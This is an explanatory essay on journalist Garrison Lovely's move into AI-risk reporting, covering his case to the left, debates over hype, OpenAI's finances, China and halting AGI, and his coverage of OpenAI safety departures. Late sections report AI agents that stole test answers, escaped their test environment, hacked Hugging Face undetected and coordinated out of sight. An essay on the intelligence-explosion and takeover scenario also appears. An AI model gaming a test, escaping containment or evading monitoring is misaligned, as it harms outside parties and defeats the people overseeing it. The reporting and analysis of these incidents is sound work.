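# Garrison Lovely on AI Risk: From Left-Wing Journalism to Reporting on the AI Companies

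## Who Garrison Lovely is and how the change came about

Garrison Lovely is an American freelance journalist who lives in Brooklyn and writes mostly about artificial intelligence, covering the companies building it, the money behind them, and the risk of catastrophe. He is both a socialist and an effective altruist, which few people are. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and impartial reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and its donors were early funders of work on AI safety. Since 2023 Lovely has been trying to get the left to take seriously the existential risk from AI, or x-risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity.

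His best-known earlier piece is a cover story for The Nation, *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (2023), about his time at the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. He had also written for Jacobin, Vox and Current Affairs, and he hosts an interview podcast called The Most Interesting People I Know. On the About page of his newsletter, Obsolete, he lists psychedelics, prisons, fish welfare and alternatives to the police among his subjects, along with interviews with the rock singers Michael Stipe and Conor Oberst. AI has since replaced most of these subjects in his work. Lovely is still on the left, but he has changed his subject, the problem he puts first, and how seriously he takes the danger.

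### McKinsey, Trump and effective altruism

Lovely told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024) that he "radicalized to the Left and Effective Altruism around the same time". He attributed this to Donald Trump's election in 2016 and to the clients he served at McKinsey.

In the summer of 2015, as a 21-year-old intern, Lovely joined a McKinsey team that was supposed to reduce violence at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex. He and his colleagues interviewed dozens of staff, but he cannot recall the team talking to any prisoners. The city paid McKinsey $27.5 million, and guards' use of force went up. ProPublica found that jail officials and consultants had jointly rigged the trial housing units where McKinsey claimed violence had fallen by more than half. McKinsey denied rigging the units.

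The other client was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Lovely had started full-time at McKinsey in September 2016 and joined the ICE project in January 2017, thinking of it as human-resources work. Then Trump made nearly every undocumented immigrant a target for deportation and told ICE to hire 10,000 more deportation officers. Lovely was now modeling how the agency could find those officers. In February, about fifteen uneasy consultants joined a call with Richard Elder, the senior partner who managed the ICE relationship, and Elder told them that the firm did execution, not policy. Lovely asked what, on that principle, would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire more efficiently. He remembers Elder muttering something about a values-based organization. Elder did not respond to Lovely's requests for comment,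 and Lovely warns in The Nation that some of the details come from memory alone.

He stayed on the project, where he pushed for the slowest hiring schedule he could get. After three more assignments, he left the firm on its advice. In 2019 he published an anonymous essay about McKinsey in Current Affairs, which started his career in journalism. *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World* (Savage, 2023) quotes the essay, in which Lovely wrote that he had joined "hoping to change the world from the inside" and found himself helping to spread authoritarianism and extend markets into all parts of life. In June 2019 police arrested him and 35 others for blocking traffic outside an ICE detention center in New Jersey.

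By his own account, Lovely was already on the left before he joined McKinsey. In college he had cofounded a student group for prison reform, and he arrived at Rikers as something close to a prison abolitionist, with probably the most radical views on the team. So the consulting years and the election moved him further left. At McKinsey he seems to have lost the belief that decent people inside a powerful institution can steer it. He draws on that lesson in his writing on AI. When Greenberg suggested that large companies end up doing whatever makes them money, whoever is in charge, Lovely agreed. He had just made a similar point about the AI companies, saying that the private worries of Sam Altman at OpenAI or Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind matter less than the competition between their firms.

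Lovely came across effective altruism (EA) in 2017, the year of the ICE project. He disclosed in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, his January 2024 cover story for Jacobin, that he began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to nonprofits working on global health and against factory farming. He also volunteered as an organizer of a local EA group and worked at a nonprofit concerned with global poverty. He did not feel that EA and socialism were opposed. He told Greenberg that effective altruists and socialists are both radical egalitarians who think a stranger overseas matters as much as a neighbor, and that both are appalled that people die of preventable diseases when about $5,000 could save a life and others own billions. Effective altruists conclude that the rich should donate more, while socialists conclude that society distributes its resources badly. Lovely thinks socialism is the better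 guide to who has power and why, a question he finds effective altruists rarely ask.

He also admitted that there is friction between EA and the left. EA has depended on donations from billionaires, which many on the left find repellent, and its members have mostly preferred persuading powerful people in private to building a mass movement. Lovely may find the two easier to reconcile because he is a gradualist socialist who distrusts changing everything at once. He would take health care and natural monopolies such as electricity out of private hands, and he likes the German practice of putting workers on company boards.

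Lovely writes in Jacobin that he at first looked at the people in EA who worried about AI "with some wariness", because the problem was uncertain and a great deal of avoidable suffering was happening already. He objected to their priorities without denying the risk. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 has good reason to hesitate before paying for research on a machine that nobody has built.

### From wariness to a book called Obsolete

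In September 2022, Lovely argued in Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* that socialists should welcome longtermism, the view, popular in EA, that we should give heavy weight to people not yet born when deciding what to do now. He begins with climate change and a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and it injures a child a century later. The person who left the glass is just as much to blame even though the child had not yet been born. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to think human extinction is much worse than a disaster people survive, because extinction also prevents everyone who would have come later from existing. Lovely drew that conclusion explicitly in the 2024 cover story. He seems to have made no public estimate before 2023 of how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

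OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In a late 2024 interview with Nathan J. Robinson of Current Affairs, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely said he had been interested in AI since college, mostly because of the questions it raises about consciousness and about whose values a powerful system would have. When many people began writing about AI, he held off because he had no technical background and assumed others would do it better. But he found that much of their work either repeated press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand, and he "figured I could do a bit better than that, hopefully".

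That explains why Lovely began covering AI, but not why his beliefs about it changed. He told Robinson that AI deserved attention even from people who doubt it will ever rival human intelligence, because the expectation that it will was already driving large decisions. A reporter could cover AI for that reason and remain a skeptic.

The belief appears at the end of Lovely's research for the Jacobin story. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* recounts that he spent five months on it and talked or wrote to three dozen people, from the founders of the AI safety field to some of its harshest critics. In the article, he mostly reports other people's odds. Nearly half of the machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The philosopher David Chalmers told him that even a 5 percent chance of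 human-level AI would be something to worry about. Lovely cautiously concludes that averaging the experts' estimates might give "at least a few-percent chance" of extinction, which could be enough to make it the most important thing in the world. He still calls the risk speculative. Uncertainty had once kept him away from the subject, but he now saw a chance of a few percent as a reason to pay attention.

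Lovely does not name a particular argument or moment that led to the change in any of these accounts. The best guess is that he was influenced by the standing of the people who had started to worry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, went public with their fears in May 2023, and Lovely mentions both near the top of his article. This guess rests on how he wrote the piece, and he may remember it differently.

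After January 2024, AI risk became Lovely's main subject. That spring, he told his podcast audience that he had "started focusing [his] journalism on the topic" as he introduced a conversation with Bengio, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. In August he wrote in The Nation about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, and his newsletter later covered OpenAI's attempt to become a more ordinary business. His book, also called Obsolete, came out from OR Books and The Nation at the end of September 2026. In an April 2026 post on Obsolete, Lovely said the book had taken him nearly three years, so he must have begun around the middle of 2023, at about the same time as the Jacobin research.

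The same post documents a later change of mind much better than any source documents the first. In 2024 Lovely was still looking for ways to build advanced AI more safely. He told Greenberg that an international research consortium was worth exploring, similar to CERN (the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly), though he conceded that it might speed things up. By 2026 he wanted the companies to stop trying to build machines that replace human labor altogether. He writes that he had been proposing milder measures so that important people would not think him naive. "The first person I needed to convince was myself", he says of the idea that anyone could stop this effort. This time he names what convinced him. He cites the sudden growth of public concern about AI and the history of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan around on arms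 control. The subtitle of his book also changed, from "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence", which is still on the Omidyar Network's *Garrison Lovely* page, to a published version that ends with "and How to Stop It".

His politics and publishers barely changed. He has written for Jacobin about a freezing Brooklyn jail, a district attorney's race and, recently, computers as tools of labor discipline. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of his book, treats it as a study in political economy. Effective altruists also see him as a socialist. In *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story* (2024), about the fight over the California bill, the blogger Scott Alexander called Lovely "one of our few really committed socialists" and mentioned having clashed with him over it.

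### The three camps

Lovely sorts the people who argue about AI into three camps, and a newcomer needs to know them to follow almost anything he writes. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. OpenAI instead defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet OpenAI's definition by doing most paid jobs better than people do, regardless of what else it could do. Lovely is most interested in this economic side of AGI.

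AI safety advocates think AGI is possible, perhaps soon, and fear that people will lose control of it or use it to do something catastrophic, such as make a new biological weapon. They think it could do harm without hating anyone. In Jacobin, Lovely borrows Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. These advocates include Hinton, Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who did most to start the field. Many of them come from EA, though the worry is older than EA and has spread well beyond it.

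AI ethics advocates focus on current harms, such as biased software in lending and criminal justice, surveillance of workers, and systems that make things up. Lovely interviewed two of the best known advocates, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. Many in this camp think talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound more impressive than they are and draws attention away from the people those products already hurt.

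The boosters agree with the safety advocates that AGI is coming, but they expect it to make nearly everything better, and they fear regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen is the most prominent of them. The most extreme are the "effective accelerationists", whose founder has said it would be fine for AI to replace humanity.

The safety and ethics advocates both want to restrain the same companies, and Lovely thinks they should get along, but he gave Greenberg several reasons why they mostly don't. To fear extinction you have to believe that AI is, or will be, extremely capable, while the ethics advocates spend much of their time showing how badly it works, so each side's evidence is awkward for the other. For someone who believes in even a 1 percent chance of the end of the world, that risk outweighs every other problem with AI, and people working on those other problems notice that theirs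 are treated as less important. The safety advocates are also whiter, more male and less used to activism. Raji told Lovely that a lot of the animosity comes from one side having far more money and power.

This sorting is rough, and Lovely's own reporting includes people who don't fit it. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, has also done research on reducing algorithmic bias. The heads of the leading AI companies are even harder to place. Lovely believes that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are all convinced the existential risk is real. Their beliefs would make them safety advocates, but they are building AI as fast as anyone.

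### Money and affiliations

Lovely discloses his ties to the safety camp. A grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund partly pays for his newsletter, Obsolete. He doesn't give the amount on the About page, but writes that "Obsolete maintains complete editorial independence." He was also a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization.

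Before the Jacobin story, Lovely received a one-time grant from EA Funds, which pools and distributes effective altruists' donations, to support publishing work at New York Focus, a nonprofit newsroom that covers New York politics. EA Funds gets money from Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety organizations. Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz finances Open Philanthropy, which had also given OpenAI $30 million for safety work two years before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Lovely disclosed all of this to Jacobin's readers, along with his years of donating and volunteering.

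The New York Focus grant looks harmless, since it paid for coverage of state and city politics. The newsletter grant deserves more thought, because a fund set up to promote AI safety is supporting a journalist who reports on disputes between safety advocates and AI companies. The grant is weak evidence that money changed his mind, since he had been in EA for about six years before he wrote seriously about AI, and spent much of that time giving to other causes. But he does sympathize with the safety advocates in his reporting, and his claims about OpenAI are most reliable where documents or other newsrooms support them.

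## The case put to the left, and how it has held up

Lovely wrote *Can Humanity Survive AI?* for socialists, who had warned about biased software and automation but had mostly ignored the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. The argument runs through a long article full of interviews. In order, its premises are:

1. The AI companies are trying to build a replacement for human labor. Employers already use AI to watch and control workers, but they would rather have a worker who needs no wages or bathroom breaks and can't join a union.
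2. Competition for profit makes the companies cut corners on safety, whatever their founders intended.
3. A system worth that much would be about as hard to switch off as the New York Stock Exchange.
4. Even a chance of a few percent that AI causes human extinction is reason enough to act.
5. Socialists who dismiss all this give up their say in what governments do about it.

Lovely concludes that safety advocates and ethics advocates belong on the same side. In Jacobin he sets civil society groups against trillion-dollar companies that want AI to be more powerful and more profitable, and he calls the conflict "capitalism versus humanity".

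Most of this argument would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. That risk comes from what safety advocates call an intelligence explosion. Suppose a model can do most of a worker's tasks for a few dollars a day. Every copy makes money, so its owner runs as many as possible, perhaps billions. Some of the copies do AI research and design better models, which do the same research faster. Eventually people can no longer overrule the machines, either because one system is far smarter than they are or because there are so many of them. Lovely presents this as a stylized story, and any step in it could fail. But he thinks even human-level machines would be terrifying in such numbers, since they would probably be working to make somebody money.

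In 2024 his evidence that competition erodes safety was fairly modest. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and later rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, even though employees had called it "a pathological liar". Rushing out a bad product is much less serious than risking a catastrophe.

The premise about switching AI off looks stronger now, for financial reasons. In *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely describes about $1.4 trillion of interlocking deals for computing power that tie OpenAI to some of the world's largest firms. A government that wanted to shut OpenAI down would have to worry about the effect on the rest of the economy.

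### Hype and distraction

Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of tech companies. She told Lovely that talk of existential risk is "really a play to take all the air out of the room". On this view, the industry promotes stories about the end of the world to avoid regulation of what it is doing today.

Lovely replied in Jacobin by looking at who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. Only one, Dustin Moskovitz, ran a publicly traded company, and he funds AI safety work. In December 2024, Lovely collected statements about AI from the heads of the largest tech firms in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, had compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark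 Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped. Elon Musk was the only current Big Tech leader who had said explicitly that AI was an existential risk.

That is a good answer to the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy, but it works less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders did talk about extinction while raising billions to build AGI. Lovely points out that they talked about it less as their companies grew. In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his September 2024 essay on the future of AI doesn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks the early statements were the sincere ones, and he is probably right. But a young company needs attention and recruits more than an established one, so we can't tell from Altman's later silence why he spoke up earlier.

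The charge of distraction is separate, because a sincere warning can still crowd out other concerns. In an August 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Lovely cited research in which people who read arguments about existential risk became more worried about it without becoming less worried about present harms. He added that headlines about AI and bias had also become more common since ChatGPT came out. But he admitted that critics can reply that Congress has limited time and political capital. Because the research surveyed readers, it can't show what legislators will drop from a bill.

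Other critics object to the money. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's AI debate, puts the effective altruism movement's spending on existential risk at $1.6 billion and calls the policies that followed increasingly "authoritarian". Lovely answered in Jacobin that industry spending dwarfs that of both the safety and the ethics camps. That is true, but it doesn't close the gap Raji complained about between the two camps.

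The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow makes the fullest left-wing case against Lovely's view of the risk, though he doesn't aim it at Lovely. In his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he argues that companies have overhyped AI and that what matters is whom a tool serves. A "centaur" is a person helped by a machine, and a "reverse centaur" is a person whose employer makes them help the machine. In *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, Solove (2026) draws the political lesson that talk of AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people who make and deploy it.

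Lovely would agree with much of that. He blames particular companies and investors, and he described the "Amazon warehouse-ification" of work in Jacobin before Doctorow's book appeared. They disagree about whether people will keep control of AI as it improves. Doctorow thinks adding computing power to a language model will no more produce a superintelligence than breeding horses will produce a locomotive. That is a prediction about the technology, and knowing who profits from AI does little to support it.

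### Has progress stalled?

When Lovely was reporting for Jacobin, Myers West, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni and the complexity scientist Melanie Mitchell all told him they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic seemed to agree that current systems weren't autonomous enough to worry about. Lovely could only answer that companies were working hard to make them more autonomous.

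They succeeded. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (Obsolete, July 2026), Lovely discussed what he called an "unprecedented, fully autonomous cyberattack" by OpenAI's technology on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counted 19 published cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving. Anyone who still rejects the extinction argument now needs a reason other than AI's lack of autonomy, though these incidents don't prove that AI will try to take over.

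The debate over whether AI had hit a "wall" followed the same pattern. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from training ever larger models on more data had leveled off. Lovely published an evaluation of the claim that month on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Garrison. In December he announced a "new paradigm" after OpenAI's o3 model made huge gains on some of the hardest tests. By January 2025, according to Scott Alexander's summary, Lovely was arguing that progress "is becoming invisible" because it was happening in science and coding, where ordinary users wouldn't notice it.

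Lovely was right that progress would continue. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Sutskever had this kind of training, pretraining, in mind. A test of paid work bears more directly on Lovely's argument. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and found that the best agent did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5 percent of them. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3 percent.

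The effect on jobs is less clear. Lovely's Jacobin article *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields fell 16 percent in just over a year. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, also at Stanford, later found a 19 percent gap between such workers and their peers. But the title of their August 2026 paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The companies are plainly trying to replace labor, and so far the damage seems to fall mostly on people starting their careers.

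### The bubble

Many people on the left hope that the AI companies will run out of money. The best-known proponent of this view is the blogger and public relations consultant Ed Zitron, who has argued it since March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Lovely takes the industry's financial problems seriously too. In February 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made it even harder for American AI companies to ever become profitable.

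He disagrees with Zitron about how OpenAI loses money. Zitron had claimed that the company spends more on serving its customers than they pay. If so, growth would only bankrupt it faster. If each customer instead brings in more than they cost, enough growth could eventually pay for research and everything else. Then, in June 2026, Zitron published OpenAI's leaked accounts, and Lovely used them against him. The figures are in billions of dollars:

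| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

After paying to serve customers, OpenAI kept 28 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025, so Zitron was wrong on that point. But a reader of the newsletter made a good objection, which was that Lovely was ignoring the cost of winning customers. After sales and marketing costs, OpenAI was about $60 million short in 2024 and $160 million short in 2025, before paying for any research. Lovely later clarified that he had never called OpenAI profitable or its business model sustainable.

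OpenAI is now much bigger and still loses more than it takes in. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Zitron also points to debt, describing in *The AI Industry Is Losing* (Where's Your Ed At) how Oracle borrowed so heavily to supply OpenAI with computing power that Oracle's free cash flow turned negative.

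A crash therefore remains possible, though it would help the left less than Zitron's readers may hope. Investors can lose everything on a technology that works, and the surviving companies would still own the models. Lovely warns against "waiting around for the supposedly inevitable", and that advice holds even if Zitron is right about OpenAI.

### China

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that if America slowed down, China or someone else might get ahead. In his answer in Jacobin, Lovely relied partly on interviews with Chinese researchers, who thought their country's language models were at least two to three years behind. The models also depended on copying published foreign work, so an American slowdown would probably slow China too.

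In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and found no evidence for that claim. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set targets for an industry of ordinary commercial size. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, and the United States had dozens.

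Lovely explicitly did not rule out a Chinese race to AGI. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what America would do with a lead of a year or two, which the hawks have trouble answering. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and would rush to build their own.

This reply has held up less well than his others. Chinese models are now months behind the best American ones. The United States may still have a large advantage in hardware, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten times China's computing power. That leaves room for safety rules that slow American companies a little, but much less for stopping altogether, which Lovely now proposes. A country that stops for good needs its rivals to stop too, so the China objection has become more serious as his demands have grown.

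### From a pause button to stopping

For most of the time he was writing his book, Lovely's main recommendation was that governments "build a pause button", meaning that they would prepare the technical and legal means to halt AI development without committing to use them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including cofounders of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter with a similar request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lovely welcomed the letter but called a pause button "wholly inadequate". He had decided that the idea appealed to people mainly because nobody could object to it.

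He writes that the idea began to feel ridiculous once he had renamed the industry the "Obsoleting Project", his term for the whole effort, from the AI companies to their chip suppliers, to build a machine that "produces labor itself". A tractor replaces some farm work but still needs people around it, whereas a machine that could do any job would let owners replace people entirely with capital. The new name adds no evidence, though, and anyone who liked the pause button could fairly ask what had changed.

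Lovely gives a better reason when he describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" in the book. AI researchers use "alignment" mainly for the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its makers want. Lovely adds the problem of wanting the right things, which some researchers also include. He then adds an economic problem, since unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and a geopolitical one, since governments use fear of foreign rivals to justify racing. In his newsletter, Obsolete, he concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is not sufficient because a perfectly obedient machine could still put everyone out of work and make its owners immensely powerful, and it is not necessary if nobody builds the machine.

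This makes the case to the left much easier to accept. In 2024 Lovely asked socialists to believe in a risk he called speculative, but now they need only object to a goal the companies openly state. Jacobin's reviewer expects some readers to find the book's claim that a "tiny group of people" is trying to make everyone obsolete "tendentious at best", but notes Lovely's point that the companies have been candid about wanting to eliminate human labor.

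Stopping the project would still leave room for other kinds of AI. Lovely told Complex Systems that he wants more tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He would also let the industry return to the project later if it won the public's consent and showed that its universal worker was safe.

The podcast's host, Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur and writer, was not persuaded. He worries a little about extinction and thinks society should spend at least a thousand times more on preventing it. But he argued that AI relieves scarcity, which the left ought to welcome. For example, it can write the formal letter that makes a bank fix a poor customer's problem. He thinks people gave up on nuclear power after a few accidents and are worse off for it. He also objected to the distinction between good and bad AI, because a tool that predicts what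 proteins do could help someone make a biological weapon. Lovely didn't really answer that point. His proposal needs a legal definition of the machine he wants to ban, and saying that it isn't AlphaFold is only a start.

Lovely offers the Nuclear Freeze as proof that stopping is achievable. This American mass movement of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It probably helped turn Ronald Reagan toward arms control, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power is at least as good an explanation for the treaty that Reagan signed in 1987. The freeze itself never happened. The precedent supports the idea that a popular movement can push a hostile government into negotiations, but it doesn't show that stopping is achievable.

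### Has the alliance formed?

In 2024 Lovely complained that the left was "conspicuously quiet" about extinction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the American left, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes about as far as Lovely does. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 under the headline *'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not become law.

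There is no sign that he was involved in the bill. His book came out the same month, and in August he had spoken of Sanders's interest in existential risk with satisfaction, but as an observer. He found it ironic that the most prominent leftists were now taking the danger most seriously, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and other early safety advocates had never been very friendly to the left.

In May 2026 Lovely reported that Google DeepMind's employees in Britain had voted to unionize, "but not for higher pay". The vote fits his hope that workers will restrain the companies from inside, though it doesn't show that these employees fear extinction.

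The sides that are forming don't look much like capitalism versus humanity. Jacobin's review describes Elon Musk siding with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen, and Steve Bannon agreeing with Barack Obama's national security adviser. The employees who signed the July letter are also asking for limits on the industry they work in.

Plenty of people on the left still don't believe in the risk. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, reports that Doctorow sees through the industry's circular financing but isn't alarmed about AI as an existential threat. The older resentments between the safety and ethics camps also haven't clearly faded. Google forced out the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticizing language models. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked there at the time, didn't sign the staff letter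 supporting her, and he later told CNN that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his own. Yet both Gebru and GovAI, a think tank from the safety camp, have called for stronger protections for AI whistleblowers.

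## Reporting on safety staff, company promises and SB 1047

Whistleblower protection became a cause in AI largely because of OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing employees would lose their vested shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. Most of the other big stories about safety at OpenAI also came from reporters other than Lovely. In 2024 he usually did more modest work, comparing what the company had said with what it was doing.

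### Chips and departures

An early example is Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, from February 2024. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. He was trying to end a chip shortage that he had earlier given as a reason to build AGI quickly, even though he thought AGI was dangerous. In a company blog post a year before, he had argued that if AGI took longer to arrive, cheap computing power would pile up in the meantime, which he called a "compute overhang". The first human-level system could then use all of it to improve very fast, leaving people little time to find and fix problems.

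Lovely's contribution was to compare the two facts, which were already public. The contradiction is real, though Altman had a possible reply. An overhang is computing power that nobody is using yet, and if OpenAI trained bigger models as quickly as new chips arrived, progress would speed up without a sudden jump. Lovely also predicted, correctly, that Altman would not raise $7 trillion. That was a safe prediction, but OpenAI's later computing deals, worth about $1.4 trillion, suggest that he was right about the direction OpenAI was taking. He had no direct evidence for his guess that the chip plans had worsened Altman's relations with the board that briefly fired him in 2023.

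In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced that he was resigning after more than six years. In *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, Lovely (2024) pointed out that OpenAI was also breaking up the AGI readiness team, a detail he thought Brundage had buried. Lovely also found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 still worked at the company.

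Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He said he was leaving to work more independently and because the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Lovely suspected that OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more ordinary business contributed to the departure, and he quoted a stranger on X who inferred that the executives weren't listening. Both relied only on timing and tone. Lovely also said it was "completely possible" that Brundage had few complaints, and OpenAI told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC DFW, that it fully supported the decision. Lovely slightly overstated one figure, writing that Fortune had found more than half of the AGI safety staff gone within months. The next day, Fortune (2024) put the figure at around half.

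Lovely (2025), in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The team tracked whether OpenAI's models could act on their own or help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. Lovely noticed on LinkedIn that Quiñonero Candela had left the role weeks earlier and now called himself an intern on a health care project. OpenAI then told Lovely that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group. A former employee wrote to him that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

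The headline exaggerated this. Candela was still at OpenAI, and a spokesperson said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity". But OpenAI had moved two heads of preparedness out of the job in less than a year without announcing either change. The first was Aleksander Mądry, whom a former senior employee described as the only person in a safety role who had any power. Lovely also listed five staff members from the first lineup of the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, and found that two still had similar jobs.

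### Did the departures predict the trouble of 2026?

The Hugging Face break-in happened fifteen months later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers had given two models a set of hard security problems, and the models concluded that stealing the answers was the best way to get a high score. They broke out of the test environment, got into Hugging Face's databases and took thousands of actions there over several days. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been coordinating for weeks. He also asked when OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches.

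Lovely argued in TIME in August that the risks of AI models grow with their abilities. A day later, he reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had also lost control of hacking AIs. In September, he blamed Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, calling them the "constants" at a company that kept "churning through safety leaders".

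That implies the departures helped cause the incidents, and the claim has some merit. The Preparedness team's job was to track dangers that included hacking and models acting on their own. Brundage had told colleagues in his farewell message that decisions about "internal deployment", a company's use of its own models, would become increasingly important, and the break-in began inside OpenAI's own testing. Some of his team's projects went to Joshua Achiam, who had also left by August 2026, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

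But nobody has shown that the people who left were in charge of the monitoring that failed, or that they would have caught the agents sooner. The British case also counts against the theory, because the institute exists to test dangerous models and has no product to rush out. Part of the problem seems to be that models became good at hacking before anyone learned how to contain them. The departures were a fair warning that safety had become a lower priority at OpenAI, but they weren't a sign that this kind of failure was coming. Lovely didn't claim at the time that they were, though Brundage came closer.

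### What SB 1047 would have done

Lovely spent nearly three months of 2024 reporting full-time on SB 1047 and lists eleven articles for ten outlets in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

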